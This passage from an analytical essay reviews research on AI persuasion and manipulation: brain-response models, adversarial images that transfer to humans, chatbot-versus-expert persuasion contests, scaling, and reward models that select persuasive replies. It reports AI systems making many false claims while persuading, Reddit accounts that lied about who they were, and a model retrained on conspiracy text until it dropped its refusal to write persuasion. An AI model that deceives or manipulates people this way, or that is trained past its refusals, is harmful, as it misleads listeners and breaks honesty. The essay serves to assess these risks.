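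*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, the largest recent brain model, which Meta built to predict fMRI responses across the whole brain to video, sound and text. Meta used more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, training the model on 25 of them and testing it on the rest. Its predictions were usually closer to a group's average response than one member's own scan was. Its predictions for a particular person improved further after it trained on up to an hour of that person's scans. Accuracy rose with the amount of training data and showed no sign of levelling off.

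TRIBE v2 does not predict what a viewer would do, although it may look like the system Trevor feared because Meta also runs Facebook and Instagram. The model learned from people lying in scanners, and d'Ascoli and colleagues write that it treats the brain as a passive observer and does not model it producing behaviour. Someone could use it to search for videos that should excite a chosen brain region, much as Tuckute and colleagues did with sentences, and might find one that excites the areas involved in emotion.

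### Hidden switches or shared features?

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both the 2018 and the 2023 adversarial image experiments, takes the results as a warning. In his 2023 talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, he described targeted manipulation as one of his largest medium-term fears about AI. He said he "wouldn't stand a chance" against a system that could generate video, sound and text for his particular brain, noting that he could already lose two hours to Twitter, whose software only rearranges existing posts.

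He argues that adversarial examples show how completely a designed input can control a neural system, and that because some of them also work on people, the human brain may be open to similar control. He showed the audience two pictures, one altered so that networks would classify it as a cat and the other so that they would classify it as a truck, and asked which looked more like a cat. He estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the picture altered towards a cat. This effect is much larger than the 2 or 3 points in his own data, but audience members could see one another's hands, which may have influenced their answers.

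The same results can support the opposite conclusion. If the human brain had hidden switches that existed only because of how its neurons are wired, we would not expect a pattern designed for an artificial network with quite different wiring to trigger them. A pattern that affects many different systems probably works through something they have all learned about the world, such as the edges and textures that cats tend to have. Stronger transfer to people would then mean that the pattern looked more like a cat, and people would be responding to a faint but meaningful resemblance.

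Several findings fit this second reading. When Elsayed and colleagues used fewer networks to alter a photograph of a cat, the result looked less like the dog they were aiming for. Veerabadran and colleagues compared images made with two kinds of network. About six times in ten, people chose the images from the kind whose changes followed the outlines of objects more closely. The researchers attribute the effect on people to subtle statistical regularities in natural images, to which both people and networks are sensitive. The largest effects on people came from robustified networks, whose training discourages reliance on meaningless patterns.

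The shared-features explanation is convincing for the effects measured in people so far, but it doesn't rule out hidden weaknesses peculiar to the human brain. An image designed for other systems can reveal only the weaknesses that people share with those systems. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that biological vision might have weaknesses of its own, and Reznik and colleagues point out that these could stay hidden because it is so difficult to target one person's brain directly. In their experiment, the four networks were at chance on pictures designed to mislead them, but matched people 65% to 72% of the time on pictures designed to mislead other networks. Testing with only the second set would have made each network seem much closer to human vision than it was.

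The monkey experiments targeted individual brains directly and found that hard-to-see changes to an image could strongly affect brain cells. Someone with equally detailed recordings from a person might find similar effects, but we can't tell from existing data whether they would alter the person's judgement.

Targeting an individual is also possible without electrodes, at least in simple tasks. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes a digit-reading experiment with data from 246 people, who judged nearly 20,000 generated images. The researchers fitted models to individual participants and used those models to make images that two people would read differently. The images were chosen because they were ambiguous, so the experiment shows that a model can learn where people already differ, but not that it can make someone misread a clear digit.

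Influence through shared features could still be harmful. Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues both raise the possibility of altering a photograph of a politician to make the person look more or less trustworthy, though neither team tested it. If it worked, it would probably work much like flattering light or careful retouching, except that software could do it automatically for every viewer. That would be manipulation if viewers could not tell, but far from mind control.

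### From a brain response to an action

A change in brain activity doesn't always alter what a person thinks. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, scanned 14 people while they looked at clean images and images altered in three ways. The scans showed small differences between the types of altered image, but people sorted the altered images into living and non-living things as accurately as the clean ones. The test was fairly easy, because few people would mistake a face for a tool even in a noisy picture.

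Direct stimulation of the brain can change judgements. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome trained monkeys to report which way a cloud of dots was moving. When they passed a weak electric current through cells that respond to motion in one direction, the monkeys reported that direction more often. If a picture could excite the same cells as strongly, it might have the same effect. But the monkeys had already learned to respond in a particular way to what they saw, for a reward. The current acted as false evidence about the dots, and the monkeys responded to it as they would have to real evidence.

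The same limit applies to people. If an altered image made a driver see a red light as green, the driver might go through it, so a false perception can cause an action. But this would be visual deception, and the attacker would have to know in advance what the driver does at green lights. It would not make people do things they had no reason to do, such as handing over their savings because they saw a dog as a cat.

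Flashing images can bypass judgement. In December 1997 a Japanese television channel broadcast an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* that contained rapid red and blue flashes, and nearly 700 viewers, mostly children, went to hospital, some of them with seizures. But only a small minority of people are sensitive to flashing light, and the flashes caused seizures and sickness by disrupting the brain, which is much easier than steering it towards a purposeful act.

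Searching for an input that makes people take a chosen action would require a model that predicts actions. Current brain models predict brain cell activity or blood flow, and the models in the adversarial image experiments predict which label a person will choose. A model of actions would have to learn from records of what people did after seeing many different inputs, preferably assigned at random. Online platforms already collect such data in advertising trials, where the effects are usually small.

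## How persuasive are current AI systems compared with people?

In controlled tests, AI systems have changed opinions most through ordinary conversation. They do this by arguing, as people do, which doesn't require exploiting a hidden weakness in the brain. Researchers can therefore compare a chatbot with a human by giving both the same topic and similar listeners, then measuring whose listeners change their opinions more.

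### From a draw to a lead

Until about 2024, studies usually found AI and people about equally persuasive. In 2023 Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with almost 54,000 participants. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that they found AI and people equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI worse at changing what people said they intended to do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven newer studies and found no significant difference between AI and people.

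The human persuaders in such studies often had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders more when they succeeded. They recruited 888 people for a paid ten-question quiz, with two possible answers to each question and a reward for each correct answer. Most quiz takers had a chat partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The partner tried to steer them to a particular answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

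Quiz takers gave the answer their partner wanted 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human. Both figures overstate the effect of persuasion, because people often pick the right answer without any help. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Claude raised this to 82% when it argued for the right answer and lowered it to 55% when it argued for the wrong one. Human partners raised it to 78% and lowered it to 62%. Claude's arguments for wrong answers therefore reduced accuracy by 15 percentage points, about twice the 8-point drop with human partners.

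Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, seemingly because people learned to distrust it. After staying confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, people went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, was about as persuasive overall as the humans from the first experiment.

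Elections are a harder test because people already have views about the candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports shifts of up to 10 points in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggested that Americans moved less because they already knew so much about both candidates.

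*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared newer chatbots with real campaign advertisements. In one experiment, a 30–60 second video arguing that illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state rate for college raised the share of people who agreed by 13.5 percentage points. Talking with a chatbot raised it by 20.3 points, on average across four chatbots. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement tested in an earlier study.

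The chatbots had much more time, though. In a typical chat of seven turns, the chatbot wrote about 600 words. Comparing a conversation with a one-minute video shows which format works better for a campaign, but it doesn't show that the chatbot argues better than a person would in the same conversation.

### The contest with expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with the best human persuaders they could recruit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, paid for the work and employs several of the researchers. The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They preregistered all four, meaning they published their plans before collecting any data.

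In the first three experiments, each listener rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then paired them at random with a human or an AI persuader, and the two exchanged typed messages for two to ten turns. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards the listener rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell listeners whether their persuader was a human or an AI.

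A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. Each effect below is the shift in agreement relative to that group.

The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to persuade by supplying information. The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to world champion debaters.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
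|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 an hour, about 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

To find talented persuaders, the researchers ran a three-week tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed in four elimination rounds, and hired roughly the best tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they voted on which policy proposals everyone would argue for. The canvassers, who ask strangers for money for a living, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

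The experts also had a financial incentive to persuade. In each of the three skilled groups, the four most persuasive people won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters earned a further bonus of around £8 per conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI.

The AI systems were still more persuasive than the humans on all ten topics, by margins of 3.0 to 9.6 points. They shifted people's views by about 13 points. In the first two experiments, the researchers also estimated how persuasive each human was. The best, a debater, reached 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI systems' average.

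Among listeners who at first opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the machine

Hackenburg and colleagues next looked for conditions in which people could catch up. They invited the debaters back, and 43 came. For two four-hour sessions, these debaters used a tool that let them read the instructions given to the AI system that had beaten them and practise against it. They could also reread their own conversations, see how far each had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have written at any point.

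The coaching made their messages 19% longer and gave them 54% more checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose only to 9.7 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI systems in the same experiment were still 4.1 points more persuasive.

Limiting the AI's speed and reply length worked much better. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers made some of the AI systems wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep it to roughly 55 words. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0, and plausibly anywhere from 1.7 points in the humans' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

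This result suggests that current models are as persuasive as a champion debater sentence for sentence, but write five times as many sentences. They don't seem to be wittier or more charming, at least not in ways that change minds over text.

The rules of the experiment may have widened the gap. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop the human persuaders from using text written by a chatbot, and nobody could type while waiting for the other person's reply. A campaign worker in an office could paste prepared answers. Since speed accounts for so much of the AI's lead, humans with ordinary office tools would probably lose by less.

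### Is it the number of facts?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words are persuasive because they contain more claims. The unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed ones made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between AI and humans.

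Listeners' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. Slowing the AI took about 12 points off their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much, and listeners found the slowed AI more human.

But the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims. The limits on the AI changed the length of its messages, the delay before them and the number of claims at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The paper's figures also suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. A 54% increase that amounted to 1.6 claims means that the coached debaters made between four and five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and was only as persuasive as they were, so the debaters were more persuasive per claim.

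Findings about what makes AI persuasive have not always held across experiments. Chen and colleagues told their chatbots to rely on information, the instruction that had worked best in earlier research. In their first experiment, this slightly helped three of the four models but cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. Liu and colleagues had traced part of Claude's advantage to confident words such as "completely" and "totally", but in the expert study the AI systems used fewer of these words than the humans did.

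The number of claims a persuader makes seems to matter more than their accuracy. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. How often a persuader was wrong was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that their partner had made things up. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

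### Giving real money

Because rating something on a scale costs participants no money, the fourth experiment measured donations instead. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking for about ten minutes with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

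People who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than people who had a neutral chat, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more, a lead of 14.7 pence for the AI. Clark's newsletter reported a lead of 10.8 pence, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give something, but it mainly got donors to give more.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as more than three times as effective as the professionals. That ratio is uncertain because the control group had only 341 people, and the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers had also learned to persuade people by talking to them, but in this study they had to type.

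Still, the experiment answers an important objection, because changing people's opinions does not always change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with chatbots led people to sign petitions and give money, but that how far a conversation changed opinions was a poor guide to how far it changed actions. Information-heavy conversations, which are best at changing opinions, were less effective at producing political action. For the contest with the canvassers, Claude therefore had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve.

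### What 13 points means for one person

Someone who rates a policy at 40 out of 100, mildly against it, would typically end up at about 53, mildly in favour. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Simon (2026) compares a 10-point shift to going into a bar slightly opposed to beer and coming out lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

Some listeners may have moved much further than this average, and others not at all. The 48% figure for converted opponents counts people who crossed the middle of the scale, but it doesn't measure how far they moved. A listener who went from 48 to 52 counts as converted, and so does one who went from 5 to 95. Some opponents would probably have crossed the middle after any conversation.

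Persuasion also depends on the topic. Most people have not thought hard about most policy proposals, and an opinion formed in a few seconds for a survey is easier to change than a religious belief or a commitment to a spouse. When chatbots argued about Trump and Harris, about whom most Americans had already made up their minds, they shifted opinions by 2 or 3 points.

### How long the change lasts

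Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Of the roughly 4,000 people from the first three experiments, 2,782 rated the same proposals again. They had not preregistered this follow-up, but it covers a much longer period than earlier studies did.

Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it participants gave.

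Other experiments mostly show the same fading, at different speeds:

| What the AI conversation changed | When researchers checked again | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | One week | A small part of the effect |
| Americans' preference between Trump and Harris | One month | About a third |
| Views on British political issues | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | Two months | The 20% reduction persisted |
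| Views on British policy proposals | Five to ten months | About 14% |

The first row comes from *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), in which 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot. The third comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg. The 2024 result on conspiracy theories, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, is the encouraging exception. In that study, the AI was arguing people out of false beliefs.

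*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that people's moral judgements had moved further in the chatbot's direction two weeks after the conversation than immediately afterwards. The study had only about 50 participants and the result barely passed the usual statistical threshold, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The two-point effect that remained after most of a year is weak compared with mind control, but impressive for a single 14-minute chat. Its persistence also makes it unlikely that participants were only being polite to the researchers, since few people would remember a rating for that long to stay consistent with it. No one knows what happens when somebody talks to the same persuasive system every day. The effects might add up, or people might grow wary, as participants did during Liu and colleagues' quiz.

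### Outside the laboratory

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were being paid, so they read what the persuader wrote. At 294 words a message, six replies come to more than 1,700 words of argument on a topic such as British tax policy. Most people would close the window if a stranger sent them that much. Simon argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention.

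If a campaign could get one voter in a hundred to sit through a 14-minute chat, a 13-point effect on those voters would move the electorate's average opinion by 0.13 points, and by about 0.02 points some months later. AI could save campaigns a useful but not revolutionary amount of money. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

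Getting people's attention may not be a major obstacle for chatbots. In the *Levers* study, participants could collect their full fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, so people do not seem to find these conversations unpleasant. Hundreds of millions of people also choose to open chatbots every week. A company or government that controlled one of these chatbots would already have an audience.

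As Nature Asia (2025) notes, participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and people who don't know might be easier to persuade. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that chatbots persuade less when people believe they are politically biased, and opponents of a real campaign would be quick to accuse its chatbots of bias. Labelling a message as written by AI does not seem to make it less persuasive.

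The human persuaders in the expert study were also all strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A chatbot that is more persuasive than a stranger in a text conversation may be less persuasive than a sister or a family doctor. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better than their experts. They tested only text, but they cite evidence that video makes political messages only slightly more persuasive.

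The most thorough sceptical reading so far is Linch's October 2026 essay, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Linch accepts that AI systems win these contests but calls the set-ups contrived and points out that the donations were fractions of a pound. Linch's best guess is that AI's persuasiveness, broadly understood, falls between that of the median person and that of the median professional, because its effects in the world seem so much smaller than the experiments suggest.

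The weak part of that argument is the inference from small effects to modest ability. Small effects would be good evidence of modest ability if many skilled people had tried hard to persuade people with AI and failed. But campaigns have only recently begun to use AI for two-way text conversations, so the absence of large effects may mostly reflect how little anyone has tried.

Linch also describes a case that points the other way. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users, while OpenAI's test had put the same model, GPT-4o, at about the 78th. They did this partly by lying. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. People are easier to persuade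 on a forum where they have asked for it, but the case suggests that experiments that forbid lying may understate what a dishonest person could achieve with AI.

No independent team appears to have repeated the contest against experts, so its result still rests on one research group and one online pool of participants. However, the large samples, preregistration and consistency across topics make a fluke unlikely.

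### Where this falls on the scale

On the five-level scale of persuasive power, a shift of 13 points that mostly fades is near the top of level 2, alongside the best salesman at a local dealership. The AI systems' win over four world champion debaters is weak evidence of superpersuasion, because it came at one narrow task and the tie at human speed suggests that they won by saying more. A level 3 persuader gives people a new purpose in life, whereas the most anyone did in these experiments was give away a pound.

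The AI systems also worked quite differently from hypnosis, because their results depended heavily on how much they said, while a hypnotist's depend mostly on the listener. They beat the human persuaders in nearly every group of listeners the researchers examined, not just among a suggestible minority. Listeners could still refuse, since about half of those who started out opposed were still not in favour at the end.

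A persuader who makes claims faster than anyone can check them is manipulating listeners if some of the claims are false and the persuader knows this or doesn't care. The defence is more ordinary than a defence against a trance would be, and knowing the topic may be part of it. The AI systems led the human persuaders by 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the topic, and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

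## Do larger models, special training or personal data make AI more persuasive?

A shift of 13 points after one conversation is far from mind control, but believers in the strong claim expect AI systems to improve quickly as companies train larger ones on more records of human behaviour. If they are right, larger models should be much more persuasive, and so should models that have personal data on their listeners.

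The best test so far is the *Levers* study, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) published in *Science* as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and its access to personal information, and measured how many points each change added on the 0 to 100 agreement scale. Across all variations, the conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points.

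| Change | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a single message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Software that picks the most promising of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Software that picks the most promising of several draft replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
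| Personal data about the listener | 0.4 |

Open models are ones that anyone can download and retrain.

### Larger models

A language model's size usually means its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, compared 24 models, ranging from small open ones to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best. They gave all the open models the same extra training in following instructions, so that size was the main remaining difference. Each model wrote messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues. Almost 26,000 Americans then gave their opinions, most after reading one message.

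The effect of a message grew with the logarithm of the model's size:

effect ≈ 5.8 + 1.26 × ln(parameters ÷ 38 billion)

Ten times as many parameters therefore added 1.26 × 2.3, or about 2.9 points. That is about half of the average model's effect, so it is surprising that the researchers described the leading models as "barely more persuasive" than much smaller ones. They based this partly on direct comparisons, in which a model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as Claude 3 Opus, which they assumed had at least 300 billion. The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, has "only slightly" in place of "barely".

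The researchers also looked into why larger models did better. They scored each message on its length, readability, and emotional and moral language, but none of these reliably predicted persuasion. The only reliable predictor was whether the message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. After they adjusted for this, model size no longer made a detectable difference. The smallest models often failed to meet these basic requirements, while the largest always met them. If that explains the trend, making models larger would do little to make single messages more persuasive, because the leading models already have perfect scores on this measure.

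Model size might matter more in conversation than in writing a leaflet, because the model has to respond to objections it didn't expect. *Levers* tested this on models whose training computation varied by a factor of more than 10,000. It found that each tenfold increase added 1.59 points, with a plausible range of 1.07 to 2.13. Among open models that had received identical further training, the figure was 1.83.

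On a logarithmic curve, persuasiveness keeps rising with computation, but each further gain of 1.6 points requires ten times as much. If a model moves people by 10 points, a model trained with ten times the computation should move them by 11.6, and one with a hundred times the computation by 13.2. Adding 30 points would take about ten billion billion times as much computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, persuasiveness would rise by about one point a year.

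The researchers checked whether the curve flattened completely, which would set a firmer limit. A formula that allowed the line to bend predicted the results no better than a straight line. But this is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger, and any effect on a 0 to 100 scale must level off somewhere.

Size is a poor guide to which of the leading commercial models is most persuasive. Grok 3 used an estimated 12 times as much training computation as GPT-4o, so the curve would put it 1.7 points ahead. But Grok 3 moved people by 9.1 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved them by only 8.6, although the two versions are thought to be the same size. The difference between them must come largely from post-training, the further training a company gives a model after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI has not published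 the details, so nobody outside the company knows which part of that training made the model more persuasive.

Chen and colleagues found something similar when they tested models from four companies in August and November 2025. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive both times, OpenAI's and Google's were close together in the middle, and xAI's Grok 4 was last or nearly so. In the November experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range Anthropic model, raised the share of people who agreed with it on the minimum wage by 16.7 percentage points, while Grok 4 raised it by 10.7.

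### Do the 2026 models follow the curve?

The models in the *Levers* study date from May 2025 or earlier. The contests that Hackenburg and colleagues ran against expert persuaders until May 2026 included newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The AI systems in these contests moved people by about 13 points, 1 or 2 points more than the best model of the year before. The curve predicts roughly that gain for ten times the computation.

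The match may be a coincidence. The contests used different topics, and their conversations lasted about five minutes longer. They also instructed every model to supply information, which only one in eight *Levers* prompts did. The companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so nobody can confidently place the new ones on the curve. The results rule out a sudden leap in persuasiveness between the two studies, at least in conversations of this kind, but they don't cover the models released since.

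### Training a system to choose persuasive replies

The *Levers* researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They took 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade people, along with each person's opinion before and after, and used them to train a reward model, which scores another model's output. The reward model learned to use the conversation so far to predict how much the person's opinion would change.

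In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn. The reward model scored them, and the software sent the highest-scoring one. If a listener objected that a tax on flights would hurt families, the persuading model might sympathise in one draft, give figures on who flies most in another, and ask how often the listener flies in a third. This method does not change the persuading model itself.

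A rough calculation shows what this method can achieve. Suppose that the drafts differ in their true effect by about s points (one standard deviation) and that the reward model's scores correlate with the true effects at r. If the effects follow a bell curve, sending the best-scoring of 12 drafts gains on average

1.63 × r × s

points per turn. With invented but plausible values of 0.2 for r and 1 point for s, that is a third of a point per turn, or about 2 points over a seven-turn conversation if the gains add up. Writing more drafts helps surprisingly little. The 1.63 becomes 1.87 with 20 drafts and 3.24 with a thousand. A better reward model or more varied drafts would help more.

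This may explain why the method worked much better on open models than on commercial ones. It raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. It added nothing to the effect of commercial models in one experiment and 0.8 points in another. The researchers suggest that commercial models write much the same reply each time, so there is less to choose from, which would make s small in the formula.

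They also tried a simpler method, training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The gain was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The confounding problem applies here too, because some of those conversations probably went well only because the listener was easy to persuade, and a model trained on them imitates those as well as the skillful ones.

Imitation looked more useful in a smaller experiment that Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) reported in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that others had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they trained it on text from conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained it on a collection of persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had persuaded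 people more than the other. They divided 835 participants into five groups. Three groups each read texts from one of the three resulting versions, a fourth read texts from GPT-4, and a fifth read texts on neutral topics.

Training on persuasive arguments increased the shift in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest effect, compared with the version trained only on conspiracy websites. Training on the pairs added nothing measurable. But a model that has just learned to write like a conspiracy website is easy to improve on, so part of the gain may be recovery from that earlier training. GPT-4 was also no more persuasive than the neutral text, unlike in most larger studies, which suggests the experiment was too small or its texts too weak to show ordinary effects.

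### Experiments or observation?

The reward model is good evidence that training can increase persuasion, but weak evidence that an AI could learn persuasion by watching people. Its data came from experiments in which researchers chose which issue each person discussed and how the model argued, and measured opinions before and after. Records of ordinary life rarely include such controls or measurements.

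Some researchers have found a partial substitute in public data. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Singh, Singla and colleagues, who searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs in which the same author had posted nearly the same message at about the same time, but one had received far more likes. Differences in author or subject could not account for the gap in likes. They used the resulting 1.57 million pairs to train a small model to rewrite messages, which it did better than GPT-4.

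This is a clever way to get something close to an experiment out of passive records. But a like may only show that people who already agreed enjoyed the wording. Different followers may also have been online for each tweet. Nobody measured whether the winning tweets changed any reader's opinion, and collecting more tweets would not show whether they did.

### Instructions, facts and false claims

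The easiest way to make a model more persuasive is to tell it how to argue. *Levers* tested eight sets of instructions. One only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, and had an average effect of 8.3 points. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points. Two methods that psychologists have promoted did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing begins by asking about the listener's views at length.

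The reward model seems to have learned the same method by itself. Open models with this reward model made about one more checkable claim per conversation. Across all the conditions in the study, the researchers estimate that the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The gain per claim seems to shrink as the number of claims grows. In the contests against experts, the unrestricted AI made 25 more claims than the slowed one and was 4.2 points more persuasive, or about 0.17 points per claim.

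The facts instruction doesn't help every model. When Chen and colleagues tried it in November, it nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. They also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten tactics. Opinions shifted most in conversations with a call to action, such as an invitation to sign a petition, while the use of sources and numbers made no difference. The ratings don't establish that calls to action caused the larger shifts, since a chatbot may suggest signing a petition only once the listener is already persuaded.

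Emphasising facts is also less effective at getting people to act. In one experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, emphasising facts made people 16.2 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, the smallest effect of eight approaches. A mixture of all of them raised the likelihood by 23.7 points. The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't support the cause and the behaviour of people who already did. A reward model that learned only from changes in opinion would therefore choose the wrong replies for a petition campaign.

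More persuasion usually came with less accuracy. *Levers* used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and the model's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But the share was only 62% when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. This newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by only about 2 points, and the imitation training, which didn't make them more persuasive, raised it by about 5 points.

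The researchers also used part of their data to predict which combinations of model, instructions, training and personal data would be most persuasive, then checked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These conversations moved people's views by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. The AI made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation had 6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

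The evidence suggests that the false claims are mostly a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not more persuasive. A model that has to produce 22 facts about rail subsidies in nine minutes probably runs out of reliable ones. Listeners still hear the false claims, though, and a company that trains a system only to persuade does not reward it for accuracy.

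### How well can models predict individuals?

Trevor's posts and many popular fears depend on a different idea, that a system with enough data on you can find the argument that works on you in particular. This would first require a model that predicts individuals well, and researchers have made some progress on that.

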